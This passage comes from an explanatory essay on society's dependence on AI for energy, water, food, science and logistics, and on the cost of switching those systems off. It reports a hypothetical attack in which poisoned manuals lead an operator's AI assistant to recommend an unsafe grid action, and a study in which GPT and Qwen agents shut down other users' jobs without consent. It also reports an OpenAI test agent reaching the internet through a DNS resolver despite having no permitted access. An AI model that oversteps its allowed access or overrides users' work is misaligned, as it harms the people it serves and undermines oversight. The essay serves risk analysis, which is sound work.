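*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), a newer study, reports more hopeful results. Research using AI tended to be more novel and to be cited more, though the results depended on how scientists used it. Papers that adapted AI to a field's problems did especially well at introducing new subjects of study and attracting citations. The study measured novelty indirectly, and here too AI use may not have caused the differences.

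Both studies could be right. Suppose 100 scientists each study a different topic, and 40 of them switch to ten topics that others already study because those topics have plenty of data. Each of the 40 may write a more original paper than before by bringing new methods to their new topic. But the number of topics has fallen from 100 to 60. None of these scientists has made a bad choice, and each still directs their own work. To reverse the trend, a funder would have to notice it and pay people to study the neglected topics.

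### Microscopes and colleagues

Scientists have always relied on things they can't check themselves. A biologist may use an electron microscope she couldn't build or repair, and trust a colleague's statistics that she couldn't derive. In 1976, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked far more cases than people could by hand, and mathematics carried on. Seen this way, AI is one more instrument. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier proposal to treat AI as a "computational microscope", though it says the proposal also allows that AI might one day understand things itself.

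Scientists can have good reason to trust a result without following every step, which is a good answer to the worry about checking AI research. They can test a microscope on a sample they already know, and they can test the proof assistant Lean with independent checkers.

The comparison between AI and older scientific tools is less convincing when it comes to understanding and the choice of questions. Scientists who don't understand a microscope or a statistical method can ask the manufacturer or a colleague, but there may be no one who can explain the whole of a new AI proof. AI can also suggest what to study next, which a microscope can't. In *AI in Science* (2025), the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect human judgement to remain an integral part of productive research as AI searches through possible questions and tests. That is plausible where experiments are scarce, but they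 wrote before most of the mathematical results of 2026.

Even so, scientists would probably find it easier to manage without AI than the broker or retailer would. If every AI model went offline tomorrow, the Riemann hypothesis would remain proved, and mathematicians could keep studying the code. Many laboratories would have a backlog of ideas to test. Research would slow, perhaps drastically, and people who had learned to do it only with AI would struggle. But unlike a company with ten days of stock, most research can wait a few months while people relearn a method.

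## What happens when AI manages energy, water and food?

Generators on an electricity grid have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use. If supply and demand diverge, equipment may start disconnecting within seconds. Engineers therefore automated much of this balancing decades before anyone proposed using AI for it.

### From milliseconds to days

European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. When a power station fails, the remaining generators have to carry its load, which slows them down, and the frequency falls. The energy stored in their heavy spinning parts limits how fast this happens. At first, the frequency falls each second by about

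50 × P / (2 × H × S)

where P is the power lost, S is the capacity of the generators still running, and H is how many seconds their stored energy could supply that capacity. Suppose S is 30,000 megawatts (MW) and H is 4 seconds. Losing 3,000 MW would lower the frequency by about 0.6 Hz a second. In continental Europe, equipment starts cutting off customers at 49 Hz to save the rest of the grid. If nothing else responded, the frequency would get there in 1.6 seconds.

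| Time available | What has to happen | What does it today |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction of a second | Disconnect a damaged line or generator | Protective relays with fixed settings |
| Seconds | Stop the frequency from falling | Governors on generators, then automatic load shedding |
| Seconds to minutes | Bring the frequency back to normal | A central program that adjusts generators every few seconds |
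| Minutes to hours | Reroute power and switch equipment | Operators, with help from software |
| A day ahead | Schedule power stations | Optimisation software that uses forecasts, under human supervision |

The fastest of these systems don't need AI. A governor measures the frequency at its own generator and raises output when the frequency drops. Thousands of generators with different owners can support one another this way without exchanging messages, because they all follow the same rule. People control these devices by choosing their settings in advance, and nobody can overrule a relay while it is acting.

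Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar division of work for AI. It could balance a grid over milliseconds without people, provided the system has tested safeguards. In steady operation, a supervisor could override it. When operators restore service after a failure, the AI would need human approval before each high-consequence step, and in a crisis people would set its goals and limits. This is a sensible starting point, but approval is worth little if the person giving it has never restarted a grid. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises.

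### What AI does on the grid now

So far, AI has mostly taken on the slower work. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the state's grid, describes using machine learning to improve forecasts and give operators recommendations in real time. NREL, a US national laboratory, is developing a "virtual operator assistant" on a simulator of the western North American grid, according to its *Control Room of the Future*. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage grid operations and speed up studies of new connections. Utilities already use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers, according to King (2026) in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*.

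In North American grid control rooms, AI forecasts and advises, and certified operators make the decisions. But an operator with two minutes to decide may not have time to work out an alternative to the software's recommendation.

*SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical attack on a grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. The assistant consults manuals and incident records. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts it. If several utilities bought the same assistant, the attacker might fool them all, causing a common-mode failure. In September 2026, New York's regulators began an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, citing a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits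 utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued an alert at its highest level about AI and other large computing loads that draw power from the grid. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events more than 1,000 MW of computing load disconnected within seconds. This leaves the grid with a sudden surplus of power about as large as the shortfall from losing a large power station. *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners, notes that such events leave "little or no room" for a response in real time. The alert told grid companies to take seven actions, including better modelling and protection.

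### Ohio, 2003: time to act, but no alarm

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The operators' screens didn't show the failure. The operators relied on the software to report failed lines, so without alarms, the afternoon seemed normal to them. Technicians found that the computers running the software had crashed. They restarted the computers but didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked again.

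Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. People at other companies phoned to ask about problems that FirstEnergy's operators couldn't see on their own screens, and the operators were slow to believe the callers. Shortly after 16:05, another major line failed. Within minutes, protective equipment disconnected lines and power stations across the region, and about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power.

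The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have prevented it. The operators had the authority and equipment to do this, and an hour had passed since the first line failed, but like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, they lacked the information they needed.

The alarm software contained no AI, but an AI monitor could fail just as silently. Amar's supply-chain game, for example, recorded failed AI calls as orders for zero units. A simple separate program would catch the alarm fault by checking every few seconds whether the software is still running.

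Restoring power was slow. Hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River had stayed connected to part of New York, and operators rebuilt the grid outward from that surviving area. Some parts of the US waited up to four days for power, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: warnings, but no time

Before the blackout of 28 April 2025, operators knew for some time that the grid was behaving oddly, but the collapse itself was too fast for them. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, dates the first significant voltage swings to 10:30, two hours before the collapse. Later, power also began to oscillate across the network. Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations with an agreed procedure, but this left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though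 it stayed within the permitted range.

Part of the problem was that Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected to prevent damage.

Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, and too much of it pushes the voltage up. In Spain, people had to switch the reactors by hand. They had disconnected some while the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.

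Other equipment didn't make up for this. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations didn't follow the rules for voltage support and faced no financial consequence.

At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that, 928 MW more across five provinces. Each disconnection reduced the grid's ability to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. Within 24 seconds of the first disconnection, Spain had lost its alternating-current links with France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding started, but it is designed to correct a shortage of power, not excessive voltage. Cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage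 further.

The 2025 Iberian blackout cut off electricity to more than 50 million people, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The panel that investigated it found no single cause. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* reports that missing data kept investigators from determining what had set off the surge in voltage. The panel also had to estimate how much power was lost from small rooftop solar systems, because their output could not be fully observed.

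This case shows that a manual step isn't always a safeguard. People controlled the reactors manually but couldn't act fast enough. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* names a lack of automation as one of the factors. Equipment that connects a reactor at a preset voltage could have acted sooner, and it doesn't require AI. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, describes the recommended solutions as "already technologically deployable".

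People had much more to do once the grid was down. They restored supply with help from hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first attempts failed and some lines disconnected repeatedly, but that they had eight separate areas running in Spain by 15:30. Portugal's transmission system was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

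### Restarting a grid that needs its own software

Most large power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators first have to draw power from a neighbouring grid or from a black-start station, which can start without outside power and is often a hydroelectric plant or one with a diesel generator. They energise a line from there to a larger station so that it can start too. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too many at once can cause another blackout. Once several areas restored this way are stable, operators match their frequencies and connect them.

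An AI assistant could be very useful when operators restart a power grid. It could propose the next line to energise, estimate how much demand will return in each district and track hundreds of switches. But if it runs in a distant data centre, both the data centre and the network connecting it to the control room need power. If the operators can't restart the grid without the assistant, restoring power depends on a system that itself needs power. This circular dependence stays hidden on ordinary days because everything already has power.

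In a blackout, operators lose access to the assistant as soon as any equipment they need to reach it runs out of backup power. Suppose the data centre has diesel for two days, but the network equipment between it and the control room has batteries for four hours. Restoring Spain's transmission system took about 16 hours. In a similar restart, the AI would keep running, but the operators would lose contact with it for the last 12 hours. This could happen even if the data centre were outside the blacked-out country.

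The Iberian blackout cut internet and telephone connections. One of the panel's leaders called for more frequent tests of black-start plants and for telecommunications that can keep working for at least 24 hours in an outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

A utility can break the circle by running a copy of the assistant on the control room's own computers, with their own generator, or by training operators to restart the grid without it. Either way, the utility has to test the arrangement with the outside connections switched off, because a backup copy would still fail if it had to contact the vendor's server to check its licence.

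### Forecasts that people act on

Operators of grids, dams and farms plan around the weather, and AI has changed how forecasters predict it. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

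The AI model still depends on physics-based models. It learned from decades of past weather data that such models had helped reconstruct, and it started each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that also relied on one. A weather service that dropped its physics-based system to save money could lose an input to its AI forecasts and a forecast to compare them with. The comparison is particularly valuable in record-breaking weather, since past data contain few examples for an AI to learn from.

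Better forecasts can help dam operators save water. Many operators must follow a calendar that keeps reservoirs partly empty in winter to leave room for floods, even when no storm is coming. At Lake Mendocino in California, operators were allowed to use forecasts to decide when to release water, and in the winter of 2020 they saved about 19% more water than they would have under the old rules. They used conventional forecasts and made the decisions themselves, so the gain came from forecasting rather than from AI. But they could use an AI forecast in the same way, and return to the calendar if it failed.

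In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers to help them choose when to plant. The forecasts correctly predicted that the rains would stall partway across the country. Farmers could still ignore the advice. But if they all trust the same wrong forecast, a false start to the rains could ruin most of their crops, rather than only some, as happens when neighbours judge the weather for themselves and plant at different times.

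### Valves and sprayers

Software already controls parts of some water systems. In South Bend, Indiana, heavy rain used to overload the sewers, which then spilled into the river. The city installed sensors and automatic valves that direct water to pipes with spare capacity. The control software works like a market, in which agents for different parts of the network trade that capacity. Xylem, which supplies the system, says the volume of overflows has fallen by more than 70%. Other improvements to the sewers may explain some of the drop. Most sewers drain by gravity, so if the software failed, they would probably keep working but overflow more in heavy rain.

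In a drinking water system, a storage tank can give a town several hours to repair a failed pump. But if software adds too little disinfectant, people may drink the water before laboratory results come back. Operators need a separate measurement of water quality that doesn't pass through the software controlling the dose.

The farm machinery company John Deere sells a sprayer that uses cameras and AI to find weeds and spray only those. Deere reported that customers used it on more than a million acres in 2024, and estimated that they used 59% less herbicide on average than they would have by spraying the whole field. If the weed detection fails, a farmer can still spray the whole field at a higher cost, as long as the rest of the machine works and there is enough herbicide to buy.

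Irrigation is closer to being fully run by AI in greenhouses, where software can control water, heat and light together. In a 2018 experiment at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, five teams used AI to grow cucumbers remotely for four months. One team had a higher yield and profit than a group of experienced Dutch growers. The other four did not, so a farm using AI this way would still need someone who could tell a good system from a bad one.

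Farms can also share a weak point without knowing it. Many modern tractors steer by satellite signals, and in May 2024 a solar storm disrupted those signals during the planting season in North America. Some farmers had to stop work. Even without AI, the tractors' steering failed together because it relied on the same satellites.

How much skill farmers are losing is less clear. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the effects of AI. The paper draws on a literature review and six interviews, only two of them for its case study on agriculture, and presents the interviews as illustrations rather than evidence of how common such effects are. Nobody seems to have tested how well farmers work without their software, as researchers have done with pilots and doctors.

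### One agent each, or one for everyone?

In all these systems, many people draw on the same river, grid or set of pipes. If every farm and household had its own AI agent, the agents might each act in their owner's interest but together leave everyone worse off.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five AI models in four simulated settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for releasing code, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a group order or booking. In each setting, there was too little to satisfy everyone. The paper compared a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, when the agents in a team could message one another.

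| Setting and measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Release queue: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, with patients' details spread over several calls: urgent and displaced patients both rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured users' special requests about twice as often as the teams did. Some of those requests were about safety, such as a request to eat early because of medication.

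The teams failed for several reasons. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent responsible for ordering, but that agent often placed the order before receiving the request.

Some agents also shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it. A system can therefore score higher on the group's total while its users have less say over their own work.

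Sharing more information doesn't always help AI agents use resources well. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine identical agents had to choose between two services. Judging from the paper's numbers, service A could complete six jobs and service B two. When the agents learned that A had worked for one of them, they could all respond by choosing A. A would then complete six jobs and B none, although eight were possible. If each agent instead chose A at random with a probability of 81%, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. Home batteries could have the same problem if their agents all responded to an hour of cheap electricity by charging at once.

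One option is to put a single agent in charge. In a drought, it could compare the needs of every farm along a river and avoid some of this waste. But whoever set its priorities would decide which crops died. A single fault could affect every farm, and people who had stopped negotiating with their neighbours might find it hard to start again.

The experiments suggest that a group can get much of the benefit without handing over that much control. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the Claude teams. When instructed to complete the most valuable work, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, even when the lead could only advise. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator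 reached 84.3%, but it didn't have the added instructions, so the comparison favors the teams. The exception was the group orders, where giving one agent control of the checkout hardly helped, but blocking the purchase until that agent had read its messages did.

None of these settings was a power grid or a river, and real owners may refuse a rule that costs them money. But grids have long relied on common rules. Generators with different owners help keep the frequency steady because their speed governors follow the same rule. In Spain, the voltage went out of control partly because many plants were not required to respond to it.

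Even when AI manages the water supply, someone has to write the rule for sharing it. In much of the western United States, the holder of the oldest water right gets water first in a shortage. Critics call this rule unfair and wasteful, and it gives some farms far more power than others. But any farmer can read it and argue against it, and a legislature can change it without first finding someone else to run the river.

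## Which systems would be hardest to take back from AI?

A legislature can rewrite a water law without interrupting the flow of water, but taking a system back from AI usually interrupts the service for a while. Even if the off switch works perfectly, the interruption can do great harm before an adequate service is restored. If the harm would be bad enough, people may not dare to take the system back.

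### Ten days without the software

Suppose a distributor delivers 100 units of supplies a day with AI planning the work. Without the AI, its staff can deliver 40 a day. Its stores hold 180 units, and installing a replacement system takes 10 days. Customers need 1,000 units in that time. The staff deliver 400 and the stores provide 180, which leaves customers 420 units short, or 4.2 days of normal output. In general,

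shortfall = T × (D − M) − S

where T is the number of days until the service is restored, D is daily demand, M is what people can deliver by hand each day and S is what the stores hold. If the answer is negative, there is no shortfall.

Now suppose the distributor has cut its staff and can deliver only 10 units a day by hand. Switching off the AI would then cause a shortfall of 720 units, 71% more than before. The company saves on wages every day, but its ordinary results don't show this increase.

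This changes what a sensible manager would do about a faulty AI. Suppose a fault wastes 5 units a day and the vendor will take 100 days to fix it, so leaving the AI on would waste 500 units. Before the staff cuts, the manager should switch it off and lose 420. After the cuts, the manager still has the authority to switch it off but should leave it on, because switching it off would lose 720.

The totals may also understate the harm to customers. If the distributor rationed from the first day, it could supply 58 units a day before the cuts, but only 28 after them. If hospitals need 50 of the 100 units, they would get everything they need before the cuts, but little more than half after them. Rationing this well also requires the manager to know at the start that the outage will last ten days.

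The distributor could eliminate the original shortfall by restoring service within three days, storing 600 units, or keeping enough staff to deliver 82 units a day. Restoring service one day sooner reduces the shortfall by 60 units, as does storing 60 more.

The example assumes that people take over while the stores are full. But in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, predicts that companies will let AI agents respond first when software breaks, and that people will step in only after the agents' failed repairs have made the problem worse. They might even have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs. If failed repairs had drained the distributor's stores to 60 units before anyone stepped in, the original shortfall would be 540. Companies could avoid this problem by limiting how many repairs an agent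 may try before it calls someone.

Switching off one program may leave the wider activity running, for example because other companies' software has already acted on its orders. Spare copies can keep a service going in an outage but can also make a harmful process harder to stop, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

### How Maersk worked without its computers

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and wiped computers around the world. It hit Maersk, the Danish company that then ran the world's largest container shipping line. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the attack disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals. Staff took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts, and taped paper documents to containers.

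Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said volume fell by only 20% in that time, which would mean Maersk lost about two days' worth of normal business. The company put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. Some employees told Greenberg they suspected the real figure was higher, and the company's estimate didn't include the losses of truckers and customers.

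Maersk was lucky as well as resourceful. About 150 servers held copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, so that if one failed, the others could replace it. But the copies offered no protection against something that could reach every server, and NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

Maersk's staff could work on paper because they still knew how to run a shipping line. Its computers mostly kept records and carried out people's decisions. If AI had been choosing the prices, routes and loading plans for ten years, Maersk would have had to rebuild its machines and also find people who could make those choices. An AI-run company would therefore probably suffer a larger fall than Maersk's 20%.

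### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The American security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that made the software look for a 21st piece of input when there were only 20. Windows computers running the software crashed. Otherwise unconnected airlines, banks and hospitals failed together, in what is called a common-mode failure.

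CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction. Someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file. It took about ten days for 99% of the affected software to come back online. The disruption lasted much longer than the fault because the speed of repairs depended on how many people could get to the machines.

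Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Even so, the insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Health-care companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion.

Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than other US airlines hit by the same CrowdStrike fault. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Delta had aircraft and pilots, but its crew-tracking software fell so far behind that the airline struggled to match them. Delta and CrowdStrike have each blamed the other for the length of the disruption.

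A faulty update to a widely used AI model could similarly reach thousands of organisations at once. If the AI runs in the supplier's data centres, the supplier may be able to restore the old version without visiting customers, so recovery could be faster than it was for CrowdStrike's customers. But an update that makes the model's decisions slightly worse, unlike one that causes a crash, could go unnoticed for weeks, and restoring the old version wouldn't undo those decisions.

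### Seven systems compared

The table below assumes that AI makes most operating decisions in each system and then becomes unavailable everywhere at once. "Manual capacity" means what people could probably manage with today's skills and equipment. "Hard" means that the factor makes the system harder to take back. The ratings are judgements, and someone who knows one of these industries well might change several.

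| System | Time until harm | Manual capacity left | Time to retrain | Concentration of suppliers | Checking the AI's output | Physical coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Medium: days, while stocks last | Medium: staff can still arrange urgent loads | Medium: months for planners | Medium: many brokers, few AI models | Medium: each order can look normal when the total is wrong | Hard: the other systems need deliveries |
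| Science | Easy: usually months or years | Medium: most researchers trained without AI | Hard: years | Hard: few models can do the most difficult work | Hard: most results need an experiment | Easy: few services stop when a laboratory does |
| Electricity | Hard: seconds to minutes | Medium: fixed devices and operators remain, but few have restarted a grid | Hard: years, with few real emergencies to learn from | Medium: few makers of control-room software | Medium: frequency errors show at once, bad plans only under stress | Hard: nearly everything needs power |
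| Water | Medium: hours to days, while tanks last | Easy: crews can work many pumps and valves by hand | Medium: months | Easy: thousands of separate local systems | Medium: some safety tests take a day | Hard: pumps need power, and hospitals need water |
| Food | Medium: days in shops, a season on farms | Medium: farmers can work without AI at a higher cost | Hard: often one harvest a year to learn from | Medium: many farms, few machinery makers | Medium: crop damage is visible, but often too late | Hard: farms need water, fuel and transport |
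| Finance | Hard: seconds in trading, hours in payments | Hard: far too many payments for clerks | Medium: months | Hard: few large payment networks | Medium: accounts must balance, but bad loans take years to show | Easy: few direct physical links |
| Hospitals | Hard: minutes for the sickest patients | Medium: staff can use paper, but more slowly | Hard: years | Hard: few makers of patient-record systems | Medium: doctors can examine the patient | Medium: they need power, water and deliveries |

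Having little time before harm occurs and having little manual capacity are each bearable without the other, but they are far more serious together. The number of "hard" ratings is therefore a poor way to rank these systems. Electricity and science each have three, but losing AI would do far more harm to a grid without operators who could restart it than to a laboratory.

Electricity would probably be the hardest system to take back if AI took over the fast decisions and utilities let their operators go. Today AI still mostly advises those operators, so electricity isn't the hardest now. Logistics has gone further in handing decisions to AI, as C.H. Robinson's AI agents show, and a company can lose its planners one at a time without any single loss looking dangerous.

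After electricity, payments would be the hardest system to take back. Visa processed about 234 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year. Checking an average day's transactions by hand, at one a minute, would take about 1.3 million clerks working eight hours each. But much of the processing follows fixed rules, so a bank could still move money without its fraud-detection AI, though it would have to accept more fraud or block more honest customers.

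Stock trading happens even faster than payments, but people can stop it much more easily. US exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they automatically pause trading when prices fall too far. An investor who can't sell for a day may lose money, but most people can manage longer without a stock market than without a way to buy food. A short time until harm therefore matters mainly when people can't safely stop the activity itself.

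Hospitals have practice working without computers, which is one reason their manual capacity isn't rated "hard". Nurses can write on paper and doctors can examine patients, but they treat fewer people that way, and the sickest can't wait. After the CrowdStrike failure, researchers at the University of California San Diego detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospital networks they examined. CrowdStrike disputed the study, which measured whether hospitals' online services were working and couldn't show whether patients were harmed.

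Water systems are rated the easiest to take back, partly because they are local. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, with different equipment and owners, so one supplier's failure is unlikely to stop most of them. But small systems have few staff, and a town's rating could go from easy to hard in a year if the only two people who know where to find the manual valves retire.

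The ratings also treat each system separately, which is too optimistic. A waterworks with two days of diesel can survive a longer power cut if trucks bring more fuel. If the trucking company relies on the AI that has just failed, the waterworks may run out of fuel even though its own pumps and operators are fine. Engineers can trace some of these links by following pipes and cables, but Thapa and colleagues warn that shared software creates others that a physical map doesn't show. A hospital and its fuel supplier might both depend on the same AI model without either knowing.

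### Why science could take longest to recover

If laboratories lost their AI tomorrow, bridges and the medicines already in pharmacies would keep working, and people could rely on past science for a long time. The danger is that research itself would be slow to restore, since training an independent researcher often takes five years or more. The longer that training takes, the more people a field must already have who can do research without AI.

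The loss is also harder to notice when the harm is slow. People notice within minutes when a power grid fails. If universities stopped teaching students to design experiments without AI, research results might keep improving for decades while the people able to teach this skill retired. A university that then wanted to restart the course would first have to find or train teachers.

Something like this happened to the US nuclear weapons programme without any AI. In the 1980s it made a secret material known as Fogbank, then closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Relearning the process took years and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that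 the original process had relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The new process removed the impurity, and the original workers hadn't known it mattered, so even good records might have left it out.

Fogbank was one material that a small number of people made in secret. Most scientific knowledge is published and taught in many countries, so it is much harder to lose. Fields that depend on hands-on skills at a few laboratories are more like Fogbank than mathematics is.

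Science can also become urgent. In 2020, Moderna gave the first volunteer its COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. If laboratories could design vaccines only with AI and lost it at the start of a pandemic, they would have no stockpile to use in the meantime, because nobody stores vaccines for an unknown disease. The loss would cause harm within days or weeks.

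### A few suppliers for everyone

A company can reduce its switch-off cost by moving to another AI supplier, if one has enough spare capacity. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to large language models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and all other suppliers 12%. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. The three largest suppliers' shares alone give 2,770, well above the 1,800 at which US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

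The shares have probably changed since then. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023, and OpenAI lost nearly half of that in two years. This suggests that customers can change suppliers fairly easily when they have time and all the suppliers are working.

Switching suppliers would be harder if all of a supplier's customers had to do it at once. Suppose the supplier with 40% of the market stopped operating, and that each supplier's share of spending roughly matches its share of the work. The others would have to do two-thirds more work to replace it. If they could do only 20% more, they would take on 12 of the missing 40 percentage points, and no supplier could do the remaining 28% of all the work. A company's plan to switch suppliers in an emergency is therefore less reliable if its competitors have the same plan, and the same is true of a plan to hire skilled workers.

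Using two suppliers also helps less if the same failure can stop both. If each is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If they share a cloud provider that is down 0.5% of the time, both will be unavailable for at least 44 hours a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60% of the world market for cloud services in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. On 20 October that year, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted many websites and apps for much of the day.

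To find shared weak points, a company has to check more than its direct vendor. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as including the data, the model, the libraries around it, the cloud provider, the hardware and the channels that deliver updates. They also describe "shadow AI", which employees use without approval or documentation. If a dispatcher has been using a chatbot to plan the night shift without telling the company, its outage plan won't cover that task.

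Some companies can run a model on their own computers if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An outside supplier can't switch off a copy the company already holds. But the company needs suitable hardware and people who can run it, and the model may be less capable than the one it replaces.

### Stopping a laboratory and stopping a service

AI companies can switch off their own models when few outsiders depend on them. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent used a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and halted all other use of them.

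Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The company had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

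The pause may have hurt OpenAI, which lost research time in a competitive industry. But outsiders could easily cope with it, because the halted models were still in development and no warehouse or hospital ran on them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on its products for customers during an earlier two-week pause in the summer. Stopping those products within 35 seconds might be just as easy technically, but it would hurt everyone who had built a business around them.

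In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The order covered even Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

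Customers lost the models for nearly three weeks and had no say in the decision. They had little time to become dependent, though, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public only three days before the order, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Anthropic's older models remained available, so most customers could go back to what they had been using the week before.

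The same order would do far more damage if it covered every model from a supplier that businesses had relied on for years. If the distributor lost its AI for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was gone, and had no replacement in that time, it would fall 960 units short with its original staff. After the staff cuts, it would fall 1,530 units short, which is more than 15 days of normal deliveries, and it would have had no chance to decide whether to accept that shortfall.

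## Could humanity lose control of these systems for good?

A distributor that would fall 1,530 units short if it lost its AI today can still end its dependence within a few years. It can keep the AI running while it trains enough people to deliver 82 units a day. After that, a ten-day switch to another system would leave no customer short. People would lose control of such systems for good only if something permanently prevented this gradual transition.

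*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might permanently lose control of AI systems. They hand over one kind of work after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, until they no longer have the means to take it back. This scenario doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities or on AI systems conspiring to seize power.

### Why companies and governments need people

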